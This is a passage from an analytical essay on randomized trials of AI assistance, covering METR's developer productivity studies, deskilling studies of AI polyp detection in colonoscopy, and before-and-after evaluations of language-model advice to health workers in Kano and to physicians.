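and converted the result to a percentage with e^β − 1. The forecasts predicted the real times fairly well (a correlation of 0.59 for tasks without AI), and a slow developer tends to forecast longer times, so they also absorb much of ui. Adding a separate term for each developer explained little more. The forecasts also corrected for bad luck in the coin flips. The tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and without the adjustment they would appear to take 34% longer.

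This precision applies to the developers and projects in the trial. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what the trial implies about AI assistance more generally, assuming its effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. It puts the probability that AI slows developers on average at between 66% and 79%. Under one set of assumptions, the average effect could range from developers taking 55% less time to taking 193% more. Most of that range comes from the assumed variation between studies, which a single trial cannot estimate.

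### The follow-up and its failures

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, again randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. It covers 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. The newly recruited developers work on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where AI might help more than in a huge codebase the developer knows well.

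| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| 95% confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the data an unreliable signal of the current effect of AI tools. They think AI likely speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but consider the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

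According to METR (2026), the main problem was that a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even on tasks they chose themselves. Developers who expect the most from AI are the most likely to stay away, so the trial probably misses many of those who gain the most. Lower pay probably deterred some developers too. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison among those who joined, but it does not measure what the others would have gained. METR can count refusals and ask for reasons, which is how it learned of the problem.

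Developers who did join could hold tasks back. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take twenty. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 15.2, or by 24%. If the developer kept the last two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving would be 10%.

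Developers' forecasts in the first trial ranked tasks usefully, even though they were badly wrong on average, so developers may well have withheld the tasks where AI would have helped most. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they predicted savings of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the predicted savings shrank. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found the same pattern in the follow-up. AI saved about 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 6% across all tasks.

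TFD then guessed at the effect of the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were absent and had gains near the top of those observed, which gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speedup and does not present the result as a correction. The figure could still be too low, because no developer in the data had an estimated speedup above 25%, while doing the twenty-hour task in two hours would cut the time by 90%. METR's survey figure is also a share of developers, and nobody knows what share of tasks they withheld.

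Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem than refusals, because they bias the comparison after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers abandon the slowest of these tasks, the rest take less time than the full set would have, and the trial understates how much time AI saves. Unlike with refusals, researchers can check for this problem by comparing the abandoned tasks in the two conditions. They know which tasks each developer submitted, how the coin flip assigned them and how long the developer expected each to take. In the first trial, developers left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it, not counting 24 that they dropped on purpose, mostly because the task proved too hard or no longer mattered.

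The newer tools also made time harder to measure. An agent, an AI that carries out a long series of steps on its own, can work for many minutes while its user does something else. Some developers told METR that they did not know how much time to report for such a task. Counting the whole wait exaggerates the time spent using AI, while counting only the minutes of attention leaves out the time lost to switching back and forth. If the developer spends the wait on a trial task without AI, that task may take longer because the developer keeps checking on the agent. This would contaminate the comparison group and exaggerate the benefit of AI. Screen recordings could show how often this happens.

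Finally, some developers said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted. A note on this problem (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making code changes, where each document or change takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change, the engineer still writes four documents a day but makes eight code changes instead of four.

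- The old day's work would now take six hours, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would have taken twelve hours before, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies between the two under simple assumptions, and is 41% if value is the square root of documents times code changes.

If AI makes code changes five times as fast, and a change took five hours without AI, the three figures become 67%, 200% and 124%. Developers who list tasks for a trial know that AI may or may not be available for them, so their lists probably fall somewhere between the work they did in a day before AI and the work they do in a day with it. The trial's percentage therefore doesn't exactly match any of the three measures.

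### Carryover in the developer trials

Carryover would change how long the tasks without AI take, whereas refusing, withholding and abandoning affect which people and tasks the trial compares. Carryover was possible in the first trial. One developer reported that Cursor had found a helper function in the project's code they hadn't known about, and another learned from Cursor how to write a kind of test. Either could use that knowledge later on tasks without AI, which would hide part of the AI's benefit. Code written with AI also became part of the project, so later tasks without AI could build on it.

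Becker and colleagues found that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, and raised the possibility that deskilling had slowed this developer's work without AI. After publication, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours of experience. Including that person's tasks reduced the estimated speedup from about 25% to about zero, which leaves little speedup for deskilling to explain.

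The trial's records could support a better test. Each task done without AI has a time forecast from before the coin flip, so researchers could check whether actual times on those tasks drift above or below the forecasts as a developer completes more tasks with AI. Any drift would be hard to interpret, because developers chose the order of their tasks and may also have improved with practice. Randomizing the order would solve the first problem, but ruling out practice would require a group that never uses AI.

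This test would not detect habits that developers formed before a trial. In the first trial, 93% had already used AI chatbots or similar tools. By the second, one developer compared doing too much without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. A task without AI now measures how fast someone accustomed to AI works when it is taken away, which may be slower than if they had never used it. METR's figures therefore show the effect of withdrawing AI for one task, while an employer deciding whether to introduce AI would want to know the effect of introducing it.

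Forbidden use of AI was rare in the first trial's recordings, though METR excluded one developer for widespread cheating. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a revision of their interview study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report several ways to limit such cheating, including laptops that block AI sites and an amnesty after the trial in which participants can admit to cheating without losing pay or standing. These measures don't help with people who refuse to take part in the trial.

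### Other designs

METR listed six ways forward in February 2026.

| Option | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people may agree to go without AI | Reveals little about long-term habits |
| Fixed tasks set by researchers | Developers cannot choose or withhold tasks | The tasks are less like a developer's own work |
| Assignment by developer | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More refusals and lower precision |
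| Data from ordinary AI use | Nobody has to work without AI | Heavy and light users differ in other ways |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and reach many people | People misjudge their own speedup |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No human comparison group to contaminate | No direct measure of what people gain |

Assigning each developer to work with or without AI for the whole trial would stop carryover between one person's tasks during that time. It would also remove the coin flip for each task, which led people to hold back tasks they dreaded doing without AI. But volunteers would risk losing AI for all of their work, and METR expects this to make more of them refuse to take part. Those assigned to work without AI might also quit, and the two groups would then no longer be comparable. Developers would still have to submit their task lists before assignment, or those with AI would choose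 different tasks.

The loss of precision might be smaller than the earlier example suggests. If forecasts again captured most of the difference between developers, reducing the standard deviation between them from 0.3 to 0.1, the standard error would be 0.09, compared with 0.075 for task-by-task assignment. But developers also differ in how much AI helps them. About a quarter of those in the first trial were faster with it, and this variation adds noise when different people are in the two groups. I would worry more about which developers refuse or quit, because recruiting more developers of the same kind would not fix that.

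METR has since tried a design in which everyone uses AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't withhold tasks. However, the pilot measures only the advantage of one model over another on a single task, and people in the Opus group could still use techniques they had learned from newer models elsewhere.

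*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes preserving a comparison with unaided work by estimating once how long a set of tasks takes without AI, then timing people on the same tasks with each new model. It suggests this would cost roughly $10,000 per model for 50 tasks of about an hour each. New AI can't contaminate a baseline fixed in advance, but the result is only as accurate as that baseline, and each task must be done by someone who hasn't seen it before.

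### What the trials measured and what they left out

Both trials measured time, so a security flaw would not affect a developer's result unless a reviewer noticed it. The first trial, run on demanding projects with experienced maintainers, has some indirect evidence about quality. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not, a difference that chance could easily produce, and METR judged the submitted code to be of similar quality. In the follow-up, some developers said that AI changed the quality of their code or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, which the trial's main measure does not capture.

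AI can also move work onto people outside the comparison. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The firms did not adopt at random, so this is weaker evidence than a trial would provide, but it covers the added work for reviewers, which METR's time reports leave out. A trial could also record reviewers' hours and have people search the code for vulnerabilities without knowing which parts were written with AI.

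Self-reports are a poor substitute for these measurements. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on how long their work took by about 40 percentage points, just after doing it. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could examine public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

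METR is interested in these numbers partly for safety reasons. It told the developers in the first trial that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research, because faster research would produce better AI, which could speed up research again. For that purpose, underestimating the speedup is the dangerous error. Developers lower the estimate when they refuse to take part, withhold tasks or abandon them. These problems will probably grow as AI improves, so such a trial could keep finding modest gains while the developers it fails to recruit are working several times faster.

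## Colonoscopy patients assigned to AI while their doctors did both kinds of examination

METR's developers could hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube, have less opportunity to do this, because patients come by appointment and a clinic can schedule when its AI is on or off. Researchers have run dozens of randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel. Most randomize patients, and the same endoscopists work with and without the AI, so carryover is possible. But clinics have records of how well the same endoscopists did before the AI arrived, which the trials with judges and developers lacked.

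### What the AI does and how trials score it

The endoscopist pushes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling it back, looking for small growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over the years, so the endoscopist removes them and a laboratory examines the tissue. Endoscopists miss polyps either because they never come into view or because nobody notices them on the screen. AI polyp detection helps only with the second problem. It analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one.

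Most trials compare adenoma detection rates, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. A patient with five adenomas therefore counts the same as a patient with one. Clinics care about this rate because patients of endoscopists with high rates are less likely to develop cancer later. Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, cite an estimate that each extra percentage point is associated with 3% fewer cancers between scheduled examinations.

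Their meta-analysis covers 48 randomized trials with 38,986 patients, and the AI group had the higher detection rate in 42 of them. It gives a separate estimate for each device. Detection rates were 15% higher in relative terms with GI Genius, the device in the Danish and Norwegian studies below, and 26% higher with ENDO-AID, which the Polish clinics used. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an overall figure from an earlier meta-analysis of 44 trials, in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Pooling trials reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove a bias that they share. If working with AI made endoscopists worse without it in most of these trials, the average would overstate the benefit of AI, even if the estimate were precise.

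### The Danish trial

Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, ran such a trial at four Danish centres between October 2022 and March 2023. Each centre used AI for two weeks, worked without it for two weeks, and repeated the cycle. The trial is called quasi-randomized because a fixed schedule determined which patients got AI, much as even and odd case numbers did in Dane County. Among 795 patients, endoscopists found adenomas in 59.1% of those examined with AI and 46.6% of those examined without it.

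Some of this 12.5-point gain may come from differences between the patients. In the AI group, 22% had come for surveillance after an earlier polyp removal, compared with 14% in the other group, and surveillance patients tend to have more polyps. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of surveillance patients and 30% of patients with symptoms (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). If the difference was similar in the Danish trial, the extra surveillance patients would account for about 2 points of the gain. Lagström and colleagues checked whether adjusting for any patient characteristic changed the odds ratio by more than 10%, and found that none did. A 2-point shift would change it by only about 8%, so their check could have missed it.

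The trial has no figures for the same endoscopists before they had AI, but their detection rate without it can be compared with the rate in Denmark's national screening programme. Among trial patients sent by the programme after a positive stool test, the detection rate without AI was 58.1%, compared with 58.0% for the whole programme in 2022. This comparison gives no sign that alternating with AI had lowered unaided detection, but the evidence is weak because the 58.1% comes from only 160 patients and these endoscopists may have been better than average to begin with.

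### Unaided detection in Poland

Four Polish centres introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomized trial called ACCEPT. The date of the examination determined whether a patient got AI, and the equipment switched on or off automatically. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reviewed records of diagnostic colonoscopies from roughly three months before AI was introduced and three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction, to allow for the time staff needed to get used to it.

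The main comparison uses only examinations done without AI. Endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

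Three months seems a short time to lose such a skill. The analysis includes 734 AI-assisted examinations, about 39 per endoscopist, not counting those in the excluded first hundred. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that over-reliance on AI makes people less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when polyp-detection AI was running. If that is the mechanism, the endoscopists still know what an adenoma looks like but search less actively, and they might quickly regain the habit of active searching.

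The study is observational, because patients were not randomly assigned to the months before or after. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for the year, which let the centres take more diagnostic patients off their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Statistical adjustment can account for age and sex, but not fully for the reason for referral, which was unknown for 37% of patients.

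Endoscopists at a busier clinic might also rush. The records did not include withdrawal time, the time the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel on the way out, which Zhou points out could significantly affect detection. Zhou also notes that Budzyń and colleagues do not make clear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomized to that group. Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points, while the one with the lowest, 21.7%, fell by less than 1.

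Another reason for doubt is that detection with AI was also lower, at 25.3% (186 of 734), than the 28.4% the same endoscopists had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If their skill and their patients had stayed the same and the device had worked as well as in randomized trials, it should have been about 36%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection both with and without AI even if the endoscopists had lost no skill. Or perhaps over-reliance made the endoscopists search less carefully even with the AI on. The data can't separate these explanations.

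### Evidence against lasting deskilling

A Japanese study followed endoscopists for much longer. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a hospital that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. The researchers matched patients with and without AI on their characteristics, which left 4,712 for analysis. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

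Okumura and colleagues classed endoscopists as "high detectors" if their detection rate before AI was introduced was at least 25%, and as "low detectors" if it was lower. They tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves with each success or failure and so shows when performance starts to change. Both groups improved with AI. Without it, high detectors also improved, while low detectors showed no significant change.

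The endoscopists could have improved over the three years for other reasons, such as practice or feedback, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI. A larger general improvement could therefore mask a small loss caused by the AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the study took place at one hospital, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI on its research team.

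In the Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. All of them worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome, which can be measured without laboratory results, was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Before the study, seven of the endoscopists had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more.

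| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced endoscopists (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The less experienced group found more with the AI (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). Over half of the gain appeared to remain after the AI was removed, mostly because of who did the examinations, as three endoscopists with below-average rates did only 56 between them in the last phase. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 1.03, so there was no clear learning or deskilling. Practice could have masked some loss of skill, because trainees normally improve with it and the last phase came on average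 about 17 months after the first.

The experienced endoscopists are the better comparison with Poland. Their odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In percentages, the interval runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. This makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely in these endoscopists but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

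The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided work after the AI had been removed, while the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days, and deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. AI also mostly helps people find polyps of 5 mm or less, so any loss of vigilance may show up mainly in those, and the Norwegian measure leaves most of them out. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was nearly the same before and after AI was introduced (0.062 and 0.063). The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it.

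There is also some evidence that endoscopists learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six people. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the studies showing harm from reliance on AI don't establish how large or lasting the harm is, which seems right for colonoscopy. However, a patient-level trial looks more like the Polish setting than the Norwegian one, because its endoscopists use AI on some patients throughout.

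### What deskilling would do to a trial's result

Suppose a trial in the Polish centres had found adenomas in 30% of patients with AI. The AI would appear to add 7.6 percentage points over the 22.4% found without AI in the same months, but it would add 1.6 points over the 28.4% found before the AI arrived. The table also includes the same calculation for the real figure, 25.3%.

| Compared with | AI-assisted rate of 30% (invented) | AI-assisted rate of 25.3% (observed) |
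|---|---|---|
| Unaided rate in the same months, 22.4% | 7.6 points better | 2.9 points better |
| Unaided rate before the AI, 28.4% | 1.6 points better | 3.1 points worse |

If deskilling caused the whole fall in unaided detection, and detection with AI would stay the same if every patient had it, then the second row is the full-rollout effect and the first row overstates the benefit by 6 points. If instead the patients changed and the endoscopists did not, the first row is correct, because both groups in it come from the same months.

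Deskilling could also inflate the measured gain enough for a trial of ordinary size to report a clear success for a tool that barely helps. A trial needs about 520 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 7.6 points, but about 12,700 per group for a gain of 1.6 points.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling in the comparison group may explain part of the benefit in earlier randomized trials. Some results from everyday practice would fit with this. Pedersen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomized studies that found no effect of AI among experienced endoscopists, and Zhou reports that a three-month trial of GI Genius at Stanford found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI and 41.8% without. Studies that compare AI with examinations from before its arrival would avoid deskilling in the comparison group, but they have other weaknesses. Endoscopists may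 also simply use AI more attentively when they know they are in a trial. Zhou considers the suggestion hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the people who worked without AI had also been using it.

Alert fatigue could inflate the measured benefit further, because doctors who use AI in only some examinations would have less of it than they would after full rollout. In *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, the adenoma detection rate with AI was 49.9% in an endoscopist's first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40% all day. But in the Danish trial, detection with AI was slightly higher after noon than before.

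### Designs that could settle the matter

The most useful addition would be a third group of endoscopists who never use the AI during the trial. Endoscopists would be randomly assigned either to this group or to a mixed group that examines patients both with and without AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the never-users find adenomas in 26% of patients, while the mixed group finds them in 22% without AI and 30% with it. The ordinary comparison gives a direct effect of 8 points. Comparison with the never-users shows that 4 of those points come from worse unaided work in the mixed group, and that the AI adds only 4 points to what endoscopists could do before.

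Comparison with never-users would also address the main objections to the Polish study, because a suspended screening programme would affect their patients too. But endoscopists' individual rates in Norway ranged from 11.6% to 46.2% before they had AI, so a few unusually good endoscopists in one group could obscure a 4-point effect.

Measuring everyone before the trial helps with this, because researchers can then compare each endoscopist's change with the change among endoscopists who never used AI. Precise baselines require many examinations. An individual detection rate of 28% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 42 examinations per endoscopist, the Polish average before AI was introduced, and about 2 points with 400. Clinics that already record detection rates for quality control may have enough past data to do this with little extra work.

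Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. Endoscopists who start with AI do their unaided work later in the year than the others, so a difference in unaided performance between the two groups could come from either deskilling or the season. Adding a third group that never uses AI and works in the same months would distinguish these explanations.

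Scheduled AI-free lists, days when an endoscopist sees all patients without AI, could show what happens after long and constant use. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend periods of practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. They aim to preserve skills, but randomly chosen AI-free days would also give researchers a continuous measure of unaided detection. Longer AI-free periods could test whether deskilling fades, as the Norwegian study weakly suggests. If detection is low in the first week without AI and back to normal by the fourth, a trial could wait a few weeks after each switch before counting patients.

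These designs still rely on patients being comparable over time or between endoscopists. Recorded video could reduce that problem, because independent reviewers could count the polyps that the endoscopist missed even though they were visible on screen. This count would measure attention directly and depend less on how many adenomas the patients had.

### What patient-level trials miss about safety

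A higher detection rate is a good sign only if the extra adenomas matter. In the Danish trial, endoscopists found 413 adenomas of 5 mm or less with AI and 323 without, but almost the same number of adenomas of 10 mm or more (63 and 61). *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026), a meta-analysis of 13 trials, also found hardly any gain for polyps above 5 mm. Lagström and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors must remove 2,352 polyps of 5 mm or less to prevent one cancer over ten years. If AI added small polyps at the rate seen in the Danish trial, finding that many more would take almost 7,000 colonoscopies with AI. The results are somewhat more encouraging in the meta-analysis that Zhou cites, where endoscopists in 22 studies found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without.

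Detection rates could also rise while endoscopists miss lesions that are more serious. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group without AI, a difference that the adenoma detection rate alone would not have shown. The letter suggests that the AI may distract endoscopists with trivial polyps. But invasive cancers are usually easier to see than small polyps, so a gap that large could also mean that the hospital sent sicker patients to the rooms without AI.

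No one yet knows whether AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancer. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials, notes that none of them measured later cancers. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on the technology in its 2025 guideline because certainty about such long-term outcomes was very low. According to UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, a draft had favoured the technology, but the association changed it after heavy public comment.

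A patient-level trial also can't detect harm to its comparison patients, who get worse care than before the trial if their endoscopists have lost skill. The same loss could later affect patients when the equipment fails or an endoscopist moves to a clinic without it. Investigators could watch for lost skill by setting a minimum unaided detection rate from each centre's earlier records and reviewing the trial if the comparison group falls below it.

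## The same patient assessed before and after AI advice

In a colonoscopy trial like the Danish one, researchers compare patients examined with AI to different patients examined without it. When an AI comments on written plans, researchers can instead ask a clinician to write a plan, get the AI's comments and revise it. Each patient then has a "before" plan and an "after" plan from the same clinician. The weakness is that the clinician writes the "before" plan knowing that AI advice will follow.

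### Two clinics in Kano

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used this design at two private outpatient clinics in the Nigerian city of Kano between January and May 2025. The 21 participants were community health extension workers, who train for three years and are sometimes the main provider of care in understaffed public clinics. The study covers 660 patient visits, which went as follows:

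1. A health worker saw the patient and drafted a plan with diagnoses, tests and prescriptions.
2. A language model returned short comments in the style of a supervising physician, and the health worker could revise the plan.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Nobody carried out either of the health worker's plans.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
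5. The physician, who now had the test results, rated both plans without knowing which was the draft.

The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the trial's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025). Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33% after receiving the model's comments. After 95% of visits, they said the comments had helped them provide better care.

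The table shows how the physicians and a panel of outside reviewers assessed the changes, along with the laboratory results. A test counts as negative if the result was normal or the patient had no matching symptoms.

| Share of patients | Draft | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physician found an error in treatment | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| On-site physician found a medication missing | 38.3% | 35.8% |
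| Plan included a negative malaria test | 52.2% | 48.3% |
| Plan included a negative urine test | 7.1% | 10.7% |
| Plan included a negative anaemia test | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| Outside reviewers found an error (59 selected patients) | 63.4% | 47.6% |
| On-site physician found an error (same 59 patients) | 93.2% | 89.6% |

The on-site physicians thought care could have improved a lot but saw very little improvement. The laboratory results are mostly consistent with their assessment. The comments led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests, but also to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, of which only one of each was positive. Mistakes in treating the three conditions hardly changed. The physicians were an imperfect standard, since they ordered a test for only 4 of the 49 patients found to have anaemia.

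The outside reviewers, three academic physicians who worked from the written notes, were much more positive. Abaluck and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to patients with high blood pressure, for whom the comments prompted extra care that the reviewers valued more highly. The reviewers may have known more about long-term risks, or the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have judged that the extra care would achieve little. The researchers also picked these 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the draft as very harmful or the two plans as very different, so the reviewers might have seen less improvement in a typical patient. Still, a study that relied on reviewers reading notes, as many evaluations of medical AI do, would have reported a clear benefit.

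### What pairing removes

The main analysis fits

Yik = ai + β·AIik + c·Firstik + eik

where Yik is the rating of plan k for patient i, AIik is 1 for the revised plan, and Firstik is 1 for the plan the physician read first. The term ai covers everything the two plans share, including how ill the patient is and how skilled the health worker is, and it cancels out just as a developer's usual pace did in METR's first trial.

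Comparing two plans for the same patient makes the estimate much more precise. The standard error for the share of plans with an error is 1.6 percentage points. It was 4.5 points when the researchers used only the plan each physician read first, which is an ordinary comparison between different patients. An unpaired study would need about eight times as many patients to be as precise.

Physicians found errors 2.7 points more often in the plan they read first, a larger effect than the 0.9-point reduction from the AI's comments. In the first weeks of the study, a software fault made physicians always read the draft first, which would have biased the results in the AI's favor. The researchers discarded those ratings, leaving 491 visits with a random reading order, 450 of which had error ratings.

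### Why the draft is not practice without AI

The Kano study randomized the reading order but not who got AI, because every patient had a plan from before the AI's comments and one from after. It therefore measures the effect of AI only if health workers wrote the same drafts they would have written if there had been no AI. If D is the error rate of the drafts, R that of the revised plans, and N that of plans by workers who have no AI, the study estimates R − D. A clinic deciding whether to introduce the AI needs R − N, which equals (R − D) + (D − N), and the study does not measure D − N.

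| Invented error rates | No AI at all (N) | Draft (D) | Revised plan (R) | Paired estimate | Effect of introducing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers draft carelessly because AI will check | 60% | 66% | 58% | 8 points fewer | 2 points fewer |
| Workers learn from weeks of comments | 60% | 52% | 50% | 2 points fewer | 10 points fewer |

Expecting AI advice could also improve drafts, if people take more care over work that will be checked. A physician in another experiment, described below, wrote that the AI led them to think more about the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me". Health workers in Kano knew that physicians would grade their plans and that no patient would receive them, which could have made their drafts better or worse. Deskilling, as in the Polish colonoscopy study, would make drafts worse.

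Falling alert rates at Penda Health's Kenyan clinics suggest that learning is plausible too. In their analysis plan, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) said they would check whether ratings of drafts and revised plans grew closer over time. Their 2026 paper does not report the result, but its figures allow a rough check on malaria tests. Before 25 February, 64% of drafts included a negative malaria test, and the comments lowered that share by 11 percentage points. From then on, 48% of drafts included one, and the comments lowered the share by only 1 point.

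That is what we would expect if health workers had learned to order fewer malaria tests, but overall the figures don't show much learning. In the later period, the physicians, who got no AI advice, also ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative (20% of patients, down from 30%), so the patients had probably changed. The health workers also took turns in the study, seeing 25 to 40 patients each, so many of the later drafts may come from people who were new to the AI. The share of drafts with a negative anaemia test stayed at 8 to 9%, although the comments kept prompting health workers to add anaemia tests.

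The draft also affects the advice. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 versions of language models the same difficult cases with and without a clinician's reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses that included the correct one raised the share of answers containing it by 20.4 percentage points on average, while a list that omitted it lowered the share by 5.4 points. A careless draft could therefore lower the paired estimate by worsening the advice and raise it by leaving more to correct.

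### Two trials with physicians and test cases

In two trials, physicians answered questions about written or filmed cases before and after AI advice. One of them, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), also tested giving physicians the AI first. In that trial, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 customized for the purpose. Online sessions were randomly assigned to one of two orders. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could consult the AI from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the AI and revised them.

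The AI-first group scored 85% overall and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The evidence for this difference is modest because it was a secondary outcome and the analysis did not account for similarities among physicians in the same session.

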